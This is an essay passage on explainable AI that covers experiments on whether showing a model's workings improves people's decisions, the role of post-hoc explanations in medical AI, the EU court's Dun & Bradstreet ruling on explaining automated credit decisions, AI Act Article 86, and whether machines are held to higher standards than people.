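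Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The warning would have drawn their attention back to it, and in the third experiment they had a chance to notice it before the model appeared. The researchers also considered whether people were anchoring on their own guesses of the model's prediction, since those who saw the model's workings guessed its inflated figure more accurately. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing.

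The effect appeared in three separate groups of people, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But the errors were all of one kind, too many bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. The participants were also members of the public, paid between $1.00 and $2.50, and estate agents might have noticed the extra bathrooms anyway.

The researchers had found the model's weakness by looking at its workings. They saw that it put a high price on every extra bathroom, and they chose the unusual apartments to exploit this. Yet seeing the same numbers hindered people who were trying to estimate a price. What someone needs from an explanation may therefore depend more on their task than on their expertise.

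### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly found that showing people more about a system does not reliably improve how they use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment with 280 people in which showing how a model used each feature did not significantly increase their willingness to rely on it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations, and some saw the AI's output based on the photographs alone and its output based on the car's specifications alone.

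| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate conclusions as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. (The small fall from 40.0% to 37.7% could easily be chance.) The separate conclusions made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that agreement between the two conclusions did not indicate that the AI was right, but participants still found the agreement persuasive.

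People in the best-performing group made the right decision 66.9% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. The extra information helped mainly by making people agree more often with an AI that was better at the task than they were. At the rates in the table, showing the separate conclusions would help only if the AI were right more than about 55% of the time.

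In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from a pilot study with 42 people. They deliberately gave a model too little training data to predict bicycle rentals well. Graphs of its workings showed implausible patterns, such as demand rising in high winds. Participants' predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, and the model's by 121.

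These participants knew that the model was flawed and had practised on 16 cases with feedback, including eight that it predicted badly. They may have learned to correct it from the practice, or used common sense about cycling in the wind. Everyone saw the graphs, so we can't tell from the study how much the graphs helped. The results fit with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which people corrected a visible model more successfully once something had alerted them to the problem.

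### Reliability or reassurance in medicine

A doctor using a diagnostic program needs to know whether to act on its output for a particular patient. Durán and Jongsma argued in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor can be justified in believing the output without knowing how the program reached it, if there is good evidence that the program is reliable. Such evidence includes tests against known results, checks on whether small changes disrupt the program, and its record in use.

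They did not think a program's reliability was enough to justify treatment. A program may diagnose a patient correctly, but the doctor still has to consider what would be good for that patient.

This is a sensible standard for deciding whether a hospital should use a program. But Páez objects to relying on past performance because a program that is reliable at one hospital may do worse at another with different patients. Hospitals can reduce this risk by continuing to check the results. The individual case is a harder problem, because a doctor can't tell from a program's good record whether it is right about a particular patient.

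Post-hoc explanations, such as a heatmap of the parts of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis, are meant to help with this. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the case against them before defending them. Babic and colleagues (2021) called such explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise a program's outputs instead of showing how it produced them. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people could trust explanations with no real content about as much as genuine ones.

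Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the program's reasoning. Their best evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the program also highlighted parts of the image. The radiologists were more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which the explanations in the used-car study failed to achieve.

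Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors gain some causal understanding of a program if they can predict how its output would change with a patient's data. For support, they cite Páez, who holds that false models can aid understanding. But Páez thinks that understanding based only on inputs and outputs is too limited, so his work only partly supports their argument.

Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy in diagnosing acute respiratory failure fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased program gave them predictions with explanations. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. However, the fall doesn't show that the explanations did any harm, because it reflects the combined effect of the explanations and the biased predictions.

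The results may differ because the doctors could check more in some studies than in others. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see whether it contains a lesion. A doctor reading one patient's explanation would find it much harder to tell that the program handles a whole group of patients wrongly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld (2024), who think explanations don't help people verify an AI's answer and so seldom help people and AI do better together than either would alone.

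Hatherley and colleagues suggest that developers could make doctors wait 30 seconds, or give their own judgement, before showing them the program's recommendation. The third apartment experiment gives some support to the second idea. But *Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that such measures have made people rely less on wrong advice without improving their ability to tell when to rely on it. A doctor who becomes more suspicious of everything the program recommends will reject some good advice too.

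### What the law requires for a refused customer

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She demanded an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

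Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result.

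The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the system used them. A company has this duty even if its system is complicated.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended disclosing the formula, the value given to each of her characteristics and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice ruled that sending someone only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let the person respond to the decision and contest it, which she can't do if she doesn't understand the formula or has to find the one fact that matters among thousands of steps.

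The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could therefore tell the refused loan applicant which of her data it used and what income would have been enough. It could also state its rule in plain words, since its formula is simple, but sending her the network's weights would not meet the requirement.

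The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible justification that has nothing to do with how the system decided. A true counterfactual about an applicant's income would also fall short if the lender had used her age without disclosing it. The judgment doesn't require companies to describe a network's internal mechanism, but it requires the simpler account to be true.

The Vienna court had worried that a company could give a false explanation if nobody could check it. Its expert had therefore also recommended disclosing a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year. The Court of Justice did not require that the customer be able to verify the explanation herself. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could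 not exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule.

This division of labour is reasonable. Martens and colleagues note that even a short counterfactual can reveal a bank's secret income threshold. Few customers could test a credit model if they had it, but a court or an authority can appoint someone who can. The weakness is that the customer has to persuade one of them to examine the model, and in this case she had been trying to enforce a judgment from 2019.

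Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates a related right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what part the system played in reaching the decision, and what the decision mainly consisted of.

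Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It could therefore help a loan applicant even if a loan officer made the final decision after reading a program's recommendation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the Austrian customer would still rely on the GDPR.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so postponing the classification rules could lead to disputes over whether people could already use it.

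### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Neither law would require a human loan officer to describe what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many demands for transparency hold machines to a higher standard than people. People often don't know what caused their decisions, yet others accept explanations that cite their beliefs and aims. Zerilli and colleagues connect these explanations with Dennett's intentional stance and conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form rather than describe the system's internal architecture.

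Hatherley et al. make the same argument about medicine. They note that doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations may be biased or overconfident, and ask why post-hoc explanations should have to meet a higher standard.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified, for instance in automated transport. One reason to agree is that people have long experience of how other people go wrong, but a network can fail in ways that nobody expects. The network in the story used the weather to judge whether a tank was hostile, which a soldier would not normally do. Another reason is that a faulty program can repeat the same mistake for every applicant, while loan officers at different branches may make different ones.

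Another reason to look inside a machine is that it is easier to inspect than a person. Nobody examines a judge's brain, partly because doing so would be intrusive and would reveal little about the judgment. But an auditor can copy a program, change it and run it thousands of times without hurting anyone. It would be odd to give up this evidence just because we can't get it from people.

These are reasons to demand more evidence about machines, but they don't show that every applicant needs a more mechanical explanation. An auditor could study the network's weights to check that its decisions did not depend on age, and the lender could then give the applicant a short account in ordinary language.

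People are also held to a stricter standard than the comparison with machines suggests. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who blames a lack of money for rejecting a proposal but is really worried about how it would affect their own role. The lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind, so anyone who wants the proposal to succeed needs to know the real reason. Courts hearing discrimination claims also don't have to take an employer's stated reasons at face value, and can compare how the employer treated other people.

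People often accept stated reasons until they have grounds for doubt, and then look for evidence about what really produced the decision. The same approach would suit machines, and it would allow more thorough tests. If an applicant suspects that she was refused a loan because she was born in March, a program can be rerun with a different birthday in seconds, whereas a loan officer can't forget the case and decide it again.
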